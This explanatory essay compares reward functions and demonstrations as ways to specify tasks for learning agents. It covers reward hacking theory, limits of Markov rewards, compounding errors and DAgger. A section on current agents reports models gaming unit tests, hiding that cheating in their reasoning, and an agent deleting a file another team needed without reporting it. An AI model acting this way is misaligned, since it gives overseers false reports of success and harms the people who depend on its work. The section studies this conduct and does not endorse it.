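# Learning from reward functions and demonstrations: what each can specify, and what combining them does for robustness

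## Rewards and demonstrations as instructions to a learning agent

A learning agent is a computer program that chooses actions and, through training, changes how it chooses them. It may steer a robot or a car, or write text. There are two common ways to specify its task. In reinforcement learning, a designer can write a reward function, which assigns a number to what the agent does, and train the agent to make the total large. In imitation learning, the designer can collect demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or another system doing the task, and train the agent on those.

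A reward function omits whatever its designer forgot to include. Demonstrations cover only the situations that came up during recording, and they don't show why the demonstrator acted that way. Many systems therefore use a mixed specification, which combines a reward function with demonstrations. Designers hope that each will fill gaps in the other, so that the agent still behaves well when conditions differ from those of its training.

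### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a building's mail room to an office at the far end. It can take a corridor, cut through a laboratory, or go around by an outdoor path. The designer wants parcels to arrive quickly, so they write a reward of −1 for every minute of the trip. They also want the robot to stay out of the laboratory, but they don't write that down. In ten demonstrations, a staff member steered the robot to the office by remote control, using the corridor each time.

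| Route | Minutes | Total reward as written | Demonstrations | Acceptable to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 4 | −4 | 10 | yes |
| Laboratory | 2 | −2 | 0 | no |
| Outdoor path | 7 | −7 | 0 | yes |

This small problem has all the parts of the standard reinforcement learning problem, which Murphy (2024) sets out in general form in *Reinforcement Learning*. A state $s$ describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot is and whether anything blocks the corridor. An action $a$ is something the robot can do in that state. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives each available action a probability in each state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the reward function $R(s,a)$ returns a number. If the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision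 process, the model used in most of this field's formulas. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, here one delivery, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in it. A demonstration is a trajectory that the demonstrator produced, usually with no rewards recorded.

The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from the present moment to the end of the episode, in which later rewards often count for less:

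$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17, so discounting favours getting there sooner. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, and the delivery robot's three routes would score the same, since each gives a reward of −1 in the first minute. The totals in the table use $\gamma = 1$, which makes them plain sums of the rewards.

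### Three training procedures

Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The expectation averages over the trajectories that the policy itself produces. Without being shown a route, the agent tries actions, receives rewards, and shifts probability towards the actions that led to higher returns. With the reward as written, the delivery robot ends up in the laboratory even though training worked correctly, because a return of −2 is higher than −4 or −7. The −1 per minute is a proxy reward, the function that training uses. The true reward, which the designer has in mind but has not written down, would also count against entering the laboratory. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores well on the proxy and badly on the true reward.

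Behaviour cloning makes no use of a reward. It treats the demonstrations as labelled examples, with states as the inputs and the demonstrator's actions as the right answers, and trains the policy by ordinary supervised learning:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrated state–action pairs. A policy that takes the corridor half the time scores $\log 0.5 = -0.69$ per demonstration. One that takes it nine times in ten scores −0.11, and one that always takes it scores 0, the maximum. Training on the ten recordings therefore produces a robot that uses the corridor, as the designer would like. But the recordings don't show why the staff went that way. They may have been keeping out of the laboratory, or they may never have heard of the short cut. And if a pallet blocks the corridor, the recordings contain no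 action to copy. The network will still output an action, but the demonstrations did not determine which one.

The reinforcement learning formula averages over states that the learner reaches, while the behaviour cloning formula averages over states that the demonstrator reached. Murphy points out that a cloned policy can have a low error on the demonstrator's states but a large one when it runs by itself, because its earlier actions affect which states it reaches next. This problem is known as compounding errors.

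Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations too, but uses them to find a reward function that would explain the behaviour. An agent can then train on that inferred reward in the usual way. A widely used version assumes that the demonstrator follows a trajectory $\tau$ with a probability that grows exponentially with its total reward $R(\tau)$:

$$p(\tau \mid R) = \frac{\exp R(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} \exp R(\tau')}$$

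The algorithm searches for the $R$ that makes the demonstrations most probable. For the delivery robot, we can calculate these probabilities by hand. Under −1 per minute, the corridor has a probability of $e^{-4}/(e^{-4}+e^{-2}+e^{-7})$, about 0.12, and the chance of ten corridor trips in a row is roughly one in two billion. Adding a penalty of 10 for entering the laboratory raises the corridor's probability to 0.95 and that of all ten trips to 0.61. The amended reward fits the recordings far better, though many other rewards would fit them about as well. Realistic problems have too many possible trajectories to sum over, so algorithms estimate the denominator from samples.

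How much one can infer about the reward from ten trips depends on how careful one assumes the demonstrator is. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) multiplies the reward in this formula by a coefficient $\beta$, which is large for a demonstrator who nearly always picks the best option and small for a careless one. At $\beta = 0$ the demonstrator picks at random, so the recordings carry no information about the reward.

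### The same procedures in language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the same scheme, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model. The environment only appends each token to the text.

Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes it that way. The training data are pairs of a prompt $x$ and an example response $y^*$, and the objective is to maximise the average of $\log \pi(y^* \mid x)$. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm is a sum over tokens, and training raises the probability of each token in the example given the ones before it. The demonstrator need not be human. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) notes that demonstrations for models that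 use tools as they reason typically come from a stronger model.

On the reward side, the simplest case is a problem with a known answer. A program compares the model's answer $a$ with the known answer $a^\star$ and gives

$$r = \mathbf{1}[a = a^\star],$$

that is, 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) allows the test to be looser than identity of strings, so that a checker might accept 0.5 where the key has 1/2. For computer code, the check can be a set of unit tests, small programs that run the code and compare its output with what it should be.

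A common training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same problem, often about eight, and compares each score with the group's average. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25, and training makes the two right answers more probable and the six wrong ones less so. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average, so the comparison doesn't indicate how to change the model. An agent can therefore learn nothing from a correct reward function if it never samples a right answer.

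The two kinds of training also depend on different parts of a response. If a problem's answer is 156, fine-tuning on a worked solution raises the probability of the solution's wording and layout as well as the number. The checker gives a 1 to any response that ends in 156, whether or not the working makes sense.

### What each kind of instruction can supply

A major advantage of reward functions is that they can score outcomes nobody has demonstrated. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) base a research programme on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They give yes-or-no questions as an exception, since judging the answer may be no easier than finding it. Where the assumption holds, people can train an agent to do things they could not do themselves. Demonstrations require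 somebody who already knows roughly how to do the task well, and Leike and colleagues expect that imitating such a person will not usually lead to strongly superhuman performance.

Even people who know how to do a task sometimes cannot demonstrate it well. A Stanford AI Lab blog post describes a user with extensive experience of controlling robots who used a joystick to show a robot arm how to reach a target around an obstacle. The demonstration was jerky and stopped short of the target, though the user could presumably have recognised a good trajectory at a glance.

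Demonstrations can convey preferences that nobody wrote down. Driving is perhaps the clearest case. A designer can account for collisions in a formula fairly easily, but the habits by which drivers make room for one another are much harder to specify, and recordings of human driving contain many examples of them. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, warn that a car trained on reward alone may be technically safe but drive unnaturally, or struggle to make progress in traffic that depends on convention. They propose relying on demonstrations where data are abundant and on reward where data are scarce. *Right in the Right Way* makes a similar case for language models, with a checker used for correctness and demonstrations for human-like qualities.

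This is a good argument for using both, but how they are combined matters. Suppose the delivery robot copies the demonstrations wherever it has them and follows the reward everywhere else. On ordinary days it takes the corridor. When a pallet blocks the corridor, it has no demonstration to copy, so it follows the reward and drives through the laboratory. The ten demonstrated trips passed up this quicker route, which was at least a hint that something was wrong with it, but the robot ignores that hint when it follows only the reward.

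### Four demands on robustness

People call an agent robust when it keeps behaving well in conditions its training did not cover. The word can refer to at least four different requirements.

One requirement is that the agent cope with situations missing from its training data, even though the environment works as it always did. A pallet blocking a corridor can create such a situation. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) gives the example of an autonomous car that has learned from its owner's driving and then meets an aggressive driver unlike anyone in the recordings. The car keeps matching the demonstrations as closely as it can and has an accident.

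Generalising is harder when the environment itself changes, so that the layout differs or the same action has different effects, as when the robot moves to another building or gets slower motors. Murphy distinguishes generalising across states within one environment from generalising across environments, and illustrates the second with video games that generate a new level for every episode. Memorising one level helps an agent little on the next. New states and new environments are both forms of distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent saw in training and those it meets in use.

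The specification can be wrong even when the world has not changed. The designer may forget the laboratory, or the demonstrators may be clumsy or leave something out. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe that people may underplay some aspect of a task in their demonstrations because of mental load or physical difficulty, which leaves the inferred reward ambiguous about that aspect. A method is robust to such errors if it limits the damage they cause.

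Finally, stronger optimisation can make behaviour worse even when the reward and the building stay the same. If an early version of the delivery robot searched only the corridor and the outdoor path, it would settle on the corridor, and the designer would see nothing wrong. A more thorough search would find the laboratory route, which improves the return from −4 to −2 but is worse behaviour. Leike and colleagues think that higher performance makes surprising unintended behaviour more likely, but they add that a more competent agent may also be better at avoiding unsafe states, so the general argument does not settle whether stronger optimisation will make behaviour better or worse.

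An agent can meet one of these demands and fail another. A robot trained on the written reward in a hundred buildings might find the quickest route through a new building, but it would take that route even if it went through a laboratory.

### Five ways of combining them

Methods that use both a reward function and demonstrations differ mainly in the job they give to the demonstrations.

1. Train the agent to imitate first and improve it by reinforcement learning afterwards, so that it starts from behaviour that already earns some reward.
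2. Add the imitation objective to the reward objective, with a weight that sets how much each counts, and train on the sum, as Lu and colleagues do.
3. Maximise the reward while penalising the agent for moving far from a policy that imitates the demonstrations.
4. Treat the written reward and the demonstrations alike as evidence about the reward the designer intended, which is how Jeon and colleagues see them, and infer that reward from the two together.
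5. Keep the written reward as it stands, and infer from the demonstrations which states or actions the agent must avoid whatever reward they would bring.

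## Where reward functions fall short

The delivery robot drove through the laboratory because its designer left something out of the reward. Reward functions can also fail because nobody could write a suitable one for the task, however careful they were, or because the reward is right but the agent almost never receives it.

### Tasks that no reward function expresses

Much of reinforcement learning assumes that a designer can turn any goal into a number to maximise. Abel, Dabney and colleagues examined this assumption mathematically for Markov rewards in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). A Markov reward, such as the delivery robot's −1 per minute, depends only on the current state and action.

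Abel and colleagues defined a task in three ways and, under each definition, found tasks that no Markov reward function can express. A task can be a set of acceptable policies, such as all policies that avoid the laboratory. It can be a partial ordering of policies, such as one that ranks the corridor above the outdoor path and both above the laboratory. Or it can be a partial ordering of trajectories, which allows for instructions like "reach the office within ten minutes, or at least get to the lift within five". A reward function expresses a task if its returns agree with the set or ordering.

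One of their examples has only two states and two actions, and it carries over to the delivery robot. Suppose the robot makes one trip in the morning and one in the afternoon. To spread the wear on the floors, the designer wants it to use the corridor once and the outdoor path once, in either order. The state records only whether it is morning or afternoon. Let the corridor earn $c_1$ in the morning and $c_2$ in the afternoon, and the outdoor path $p_1$ and $p_2$. The acceptable policies earn $c_1+p_2$ and $p_1+c_2$, and the unacceptable ones earn $c_1+c_2$ and $p_1+p_2$. Both acceptable totals need to be higher than both unacceptable totals, but

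$$(c_1+p_2)+(p_1+c_2) = (c_1+c_2)+(p_1+p_2),$$

so this is impossible whatever the four numbers are.

The designer can fix this by adding the morning's route to the state and giving one point for going the other way in the afternoon. But with two routes to choose from, the number of possible histories doubles with each trip and reaches about a million after 20. Abel and colleagues doubt that it is reasonable to learn from rewards that depend on the whole history. A short summary of the past is often enough if the designer knows which part matters.

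To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no reward that expressed them. Random tasks may not resemble the ones people want done, so I would not read much into the exact fractions. A more practical finding is that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments, such as different buildings, but no single reward that works in all of them.

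Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied three kinds of task that people plainly want, including multi-objective tasks, where the designer has several scores to balance. Suppose one policy gets 4 for speed and 0 for quietness, and another gets 0 and 4. A designer who wants the worse of the two scores to be as high as possible will prefer a robot that tosses a coin to choose between the policies, since it averages 2 on each score. But under any single reward, that robot's expected return is the average of the two policies' returns, so it can't be higher than both. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can reproduce an ordering built from several objectives only when the ordering amounts to a fixed weighted sum of them. Apart from degenerate cases, that rules out strict priorities and goals such as "go as fast as possible while keeping safety above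 this level".

In risk-sensitive tasks, the designer may prefer a policy that always earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, even though the second averages 5.5. Economists model this preference by applying a concave function, such as a logarithm, to the total. No Markov reward has the same effect. If two reward functions rank all trajectories alike, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then the returns of one are the returns of the other rescaled and shifted, which leaves preferences between gambles unchanged. Including the running total in the state would help, because whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned.

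Memory doesn't help with modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does, such as "Always be able to get back to the mail room." A designer who knows a building well could list every place from which the robot could not return, perhaps because a door locks behind it, and penalise those places, but the list would be wrong in the next building. Skalse and Abate prove that, except in trivial cases, no single reward function expresses a modal task in every environment.

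These results depend on requiring the reward to rank all policies correctly, which is a demanding standard. Skalse and Abate point out that if the designer only wants one particular deterministic policy to come out best, some Markov reward will always achieve that. They chose the stricter standard because training on a hard problem seldom reaches the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters. They also note that specialised algorithms already exist for many of these tasks. The results don't explain the delivery robot example, because that task is easy to express with a penalty for entering the laboratory.

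### What the designer leaves out

How large that penalty must be depends on the robot's other routes. The laboratory takes 2 minutes and the corridor 4, so on an ordinary day any penalty above 2 will keep the robot out of the laboratory. The designer might choose 3, watch the robot for a week and see no trouble. If a pallet then blocks the corridor, the robot loses 7 points by going outdoors but only 2 + 3 = 5 by going through the laboratory, so it goes through the laboratory. The penalty needed to be above 5, which the designer could have worked out only by anticipating a blocked corridor. If snow stretched the outdoor trip to 15 minutes, the penalty would need to be above 13.

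Making every penalty very large causes other problems. Suppose the robot loses 10 points each time it passes somebody in the corridor and 1 point for each minute it waits. It would then wait in the mail room for up to ten minutes to avoid passing one person. Nor will a penalty on the laboratory, however large, keep the robot out of a seminar room that offers a three-minute short cut. The robot had no reason to use the seminar room when the laboratory penalty was small, but a large penalty makes it the quickest route that avoids the laboratory. The designer has to think of each consideration, give it its own term in the reward, and get the size of that term roughly right.

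*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) measured how much harm such errors do as agents become more capable. The agents were small neural networks in simulators, very different from today's systems. The researchers wrote nine flawed proxy rewards across four environments: road traffic, the response to an epidemic, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. Some gave too little weight to one consideration. Others measured the right idea by the wrong quantity or over too small an area. For each proxy, the researchers trained networks whose sizes differed by a factor of a hundred or more, then scored them on a reward they had designated as the true one.

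In five of the nine cases, the larger networks did worse on the true reward, and in four of those five the drop was sudden. In the clearest case, cars join a motorway from a slip road. The researchers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Networks beyond a certain size learned to stop the cars they controlled on the slip road. The cars on the motorway, which were much more numerous, then never had to slow down, so average speed rose even though the cars on the slip road stayed still. Testing only the smaller networks would have given no warning of this.

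Like larger networks, longer training, finer control over actions and more accurate observations tended to lower the true reward in the environments where Pan and colleagues varied them. In most cases, though not in the merging example, the proxy was positively correlated with the true reward, so the failures can't be explained simply by proxies that were hopeless from the start.

Some of the five failures are more convincing than others. In the insulin simulator, the proxy was medical risk and the "true" reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but counted as failures because they used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive. In the epidemic simulator, a larger network kept both intensive-care use and restrictions low by acting early, but was penalized because acting early was politically unpopular. One could reasonably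 defend either result. In Riverraid, rewarding the plane for surviving without shooting did no harm. Larger networks flew better and earned higher game scores.

Could a designer choose a proxy that is safe however hard the agent optimises it? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this question precise. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

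$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

A proxy reward is hackable if moving from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ would increase the expected proxy reward but decrease the expected true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. The robot may leave the kitchen dirty, but no change that raises its score lowers the owner's. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. In this house, a designer can safely leave rooms out of the proxy if together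 they are worth no more to the owner than any single room that remains.

That relies on the robot either cleaning a room or not. Once policies can act at random, with any probabilities, almost no proxy is unhackable. Suppose a trip through the laboratory is truly worth −30, and the designer's penalty of 6 gives it −8. The corridor is worth −4 and the outdoor path −7 under both rewards, so the proxy ranks all three routes correctly. A robot that always goes outside gets −7 under both rewards. One that tosses a coin between the corridor and the laboratory does better under the proxy, averaging −6, but much worse under the true reward, averaging −17.

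Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the available policies include all small random variations around some policy, then a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The proof uses the fact that expected return is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

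where $F^{\pi}$ is the occupancy measure: how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. Small changes in the policy can nudge these frequencies in any direction the environment permits. Unless the two rewards agree about every such direction, one of the nudges raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. Considering only policies that come close to the best proxy return doesn't help, and neither does considering only policies that are nearly deterministic.

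When the set of policies is finite, a useful unhackable proxy always exists outside one rare, easily excluded case. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found this small gap in the proof, which fails if the occupancy measures of all the policies lie on a single line.

The proxy in the coin-tossing example is hackable, yet a robot that fully optimised it would settle on the corridor, as the designer wants. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict, and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition, on which hacking means ending up with less true reward than a trusted base policy. The general theorem does rule out a guarantee based on the reward function alone. Any guarantee must also depend on which policies the agent may consider, or how hard it searches among them.

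### Rewards that come too rarely

A designer can avoid leaving things out by rewarding only the finished job: they inspect the result and give 1 if everything about it is acceptable and 0 otherwise. But an agent learns nothing from such a reward until it succeeds by chance.

Suppose a task consists of 20 choices, each with two options, and a single wrong choice means failure. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability

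$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576},$$

or about once in a million tries. After 10,000 tries, it has less than a 1% chance of having succeeded even once. With the grouped training used for language models, only about one group in 131,000 would contain a success, if each group held eight random attempts. Ten more choices would make the odds about one in a billion. The odds improve just as steeply if the agent starts with some skill: an agent that gets each choice right nine times in ten completes all 20 in about one try in eight.

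Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. A point for each correct choice would make the task easy to learn, but only someone who already knew the solution could award those points. Usually the designer has to reward something that tends to accompany progress, so the reward can again leave out part of what the designer wants. Skalse and colleagues describe a well-known case from a racing game, in which a boat circled to collect bonus items instead of following the course.

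There is a safe way to do it. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed that a designer can give each state a number $\Phi(s)$ and add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, without changing which policy is best. If $\Phi$ is minus the distance to the office, the delivery robot gains points as it approaches and loses them again if it turns back, so driving in circles earns nothing. But "without changing which policy is best" applies to bad policies as well. If the best policy under the original reward goes through the laboratory, shaping of this kind just helps the robot find it sooner.

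Most designers arrive at a reward function by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) contacted researchers who had published self-driving systems. All eight groups that described their process had adjusted the reward by hand until the car drove satisfactorily.

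Booth and colleagues then watched 30 experts design rewards for a very small problem. An agent lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, it becomes thirsty at random, and the goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. The reward is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Even so, 53% of the experts wrote a reward whose best policy was not the one they intended. 68% wrote an overfitted reward, which suited the algorithm and settings they had chosen but did comparatively badly with others.

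The experts tended to judge how good each situation looked by itself, whereas the algorithm adds up rewards over time. Suppose the delivery robot's designer thinks "being in the corridor is good" and gives 2 points for each minute spent there, on top of the existing −1 per minute. A direct trip now earns 4 points, and driving up and down the corridor for an hour earns 60. Booth and colleagues take their findings as support for inverse reward design, in which the agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed this approach in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017).

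Language models can now do the trial and error by writing reward functions as code, seeing how the trained agents perform, and revising the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such methods on simulated robots. It describes a trade-off between rewards that are easy to learn from but may encourage the wrong behaviour, and rewards that match the intention but are hard to learn from. The automated rewards usually beat human ones by a wide margin on benchmark score. However, on a set of humanoid tasks that included walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained policies reached at least three-quarters of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these scored about as well. A simulated care robot meant to scratch a patient's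 itch got a good score while at one point pressing on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. There were only two raters, both of them authors, but the hopping robot and the force reading don't depend on the raters' judgement. In both cases the fault lay in the benchmark's own reward, so automating the search would not have removed it.

### Cheating by current agents

When a language model learns to program, passing the unit tests is a proxy for solving the problem, and a submission can pass without solving it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models on hard programming problems, using test software that submissions could interfere with. In one version of the experiment, the prompt described ways to interfere. The share of submissions that passed rose during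 training, while the share that passed a stricter checker stayed near zero. Telling the models not to cheat delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it.

In another version, the prompt didn't mention cheating, but the models had already been trained on documents about the testing software. All four still learned to cheat. In their written reasoning, two of the models hid or disguised about 30% of their cheating, and the other two hid or disguised nearly all of it. When other models saw ten of the cheating model's submissions to earlier problems, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in about 85% of its own submissions, while GPT-5.5 almost never did.

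Some evidence suggests that learning to cheat on tests leads models to behave worse elsewhere. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues that found misaligned reasoning behind answers that looked safe. If these findings hold generally, a checker that models can cheat does harm beyond the wrong answers it accepts.

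Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, is the best current comparison of how often finished models cheat. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent told to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

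| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Other tests give different results, partly because they measure different things. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. The rate seems to be low in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2%. So many sessions now take place every day that 2% is still a lot of false reports.

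### Better rewards and better checkers

Frequent cheating is clearly not an unavoidable result of training on rewards. In the tracker, the cheating rates of two Google models differ by a factor of nearly eight, and the lowest rate in the table is below 1%. This gives some support to the view that the remedy is better rewards and that developers are already supplying them, but the tracker doesn't show why some models cheat less. Their developers may have used better checkers or trained against cheating in some other way, or the models may be quicker to recognise a test.

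Hu and colleagues provide more direct evidence on checkers. Their strict checker called the submitted program directly and compared its output with the right answer, which blocked all three tricks they were studying. But some submissions passed without solving the problem, because the model had written the expected answers to the test cases into the program. The strict checker blocked only the tricks its designers knew about, much as the penalty on the laboratory had no effect on the seminar room. Having a model review the code before delivery also reduced cheating, but the reviewing model rejected some honest solutions.

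Another approach is to correct the reward with human feedback. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that an agent which fully optimises the repaired reward earns at least as much true reward as a chosen reference policy. This guarantee is weak if the reference policy itself earns little true reward.

A designer can also test a reward before anyone trains on it. The metric in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) compares how a reward function and a person rank different behaviours. It would probably catch the mistake of rewarding the robot for every minute in the corridor, as long as one of the behaviours was an hour of driving up and down. Whether it caught the problem with the original reward of −1 per minute would depend on the examples. If the designer compared only trips by the corridor and the outdoor path,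 the two rankings would match every time, and the robot would still go through the laboratory.

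## Where copying demonstrations falls short

A robot that clones the ten recorded trips stays out of the laboratory, and nobody has to work out the right penalty for going in. But its own mistakes can take it into states that staff never reached.

### How small mistakes compound

Suppose the cloned robot steers slightly too far to the left and ends up nearer the wall than any member of staff ever drove. The recordings contain no example of steering away from there, so its next action is more likely to be wrong and may take it nearer still. A program that labels photographs doesn't have this problem, because mislabelling one photograph doesn't affect which one comes next.

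Let a trip last 100 steps, and let the robot have a 1% chance of a mistake at each step while it is in states like the recorded ones. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one during the trip is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

The number of wrong steps depends on whether the robot can recover from a mistake. With a 1% error rate, a robot that always recovers at once makes one mistake on average in a trip of 100 steps, and two in a trip of 200. In the worst case, a single mistake leaves the robot lost, and every later step is wrong too. The probability that it is wrong at step $t$ is then $1-0.99^t$, which gives an average of about 37 wrong steps out of 100. With an error rate of 0.1%, the worst case averages about 5 wrong steps in a trip of 100 and 19 in a trip of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps.

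Ross and Bagnell proved a general bound of this kind in 2010. Let $C(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of following a policy for $T$ steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. Let $\epsilon$ be the cloned policy's error rate on the demonstrator's states. Then

$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's policy and $\hat\pi$ the clone. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that in some problems the extra cost really does grow with the square of the length. It is a worst case and not a forecast. In the 1% example it allows an extra cost of 100, which is the most that a 100-step trip could cost anyway.

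### Asking the expert again

Ross and colleagues tried cloning a human player in a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. Adding more laps of demonstrations did not reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from further back, so the recordings never showed what to do right beside an obstacle.

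Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first learns to copy the demonstrations. It then acts by itself, while the expert labels each state it reaches with the action they would have taken there. The learner adds these labeled states to the original data, trains on all of it, and repeats the process. After 15 rounds of about a lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track.

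Leaving aside a term that doesn't grow with $T$, the bound becomes

$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon_L.$$

$\epsilon_L$ is the error rate in states that the learner reaches itself, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can correct any mistake within a couple of steps, $u$ might be 2, and a 1% error rate over 100 steps adds a cost of about 2. If a mistake can take the robot through a door that locks behind it, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than cloning's. The learner may also have a higher error rate in its own states than in the demonstrator's, since some of its own will be harder to handle.

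DAgger takes a lot of the expert's time. It also requires letting a partly trained agent make mistakes to collect the labels, which is harmless in a kart-racing game but not on a real road.

### When length need not matter

Researchers commonly read the $T^2$ bound as showing that cloning from recordings alone is bad at long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this isn't always so. They analysed cloning with log loss, which is the usual objective of maximising $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, where the older analysis had counted wrong actions. For a deterministic demonstrator, they proved that

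$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The left side is the expected return that the clone loses relative to the demonstrator. On the right, $n$ is the number of demonstrated trips, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and $R$ is the largest total reward a trip can earn.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of steps. Suppose the reward is 1 for a completed delivery and 0 otherwise, and the learner has a million candidate policies and 1,000 demonstrations. With $\delta = 0.05$, the clone's success rate is at most 14 percentage points below the demonstrator's, whether the trip takes 100 steps or 10,000.

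The improvement comes from treating each trip as a unit. The older argument bounds the error rate at a single step by roughly $\log|\Pi|/n$, multiplies by $T$ to bound the chance of a mistake anywhere on the trip, and multiplies by $R$ to bound the lost reward. The log probabilities of the actions on a trip add up to the log probability of the whole sequence. Training on log loss therefore directly bounds the chance of a mistake anywhere on the trip, again by roughly $\log|\Pi|/n$, so the factor of $T$ disappears.

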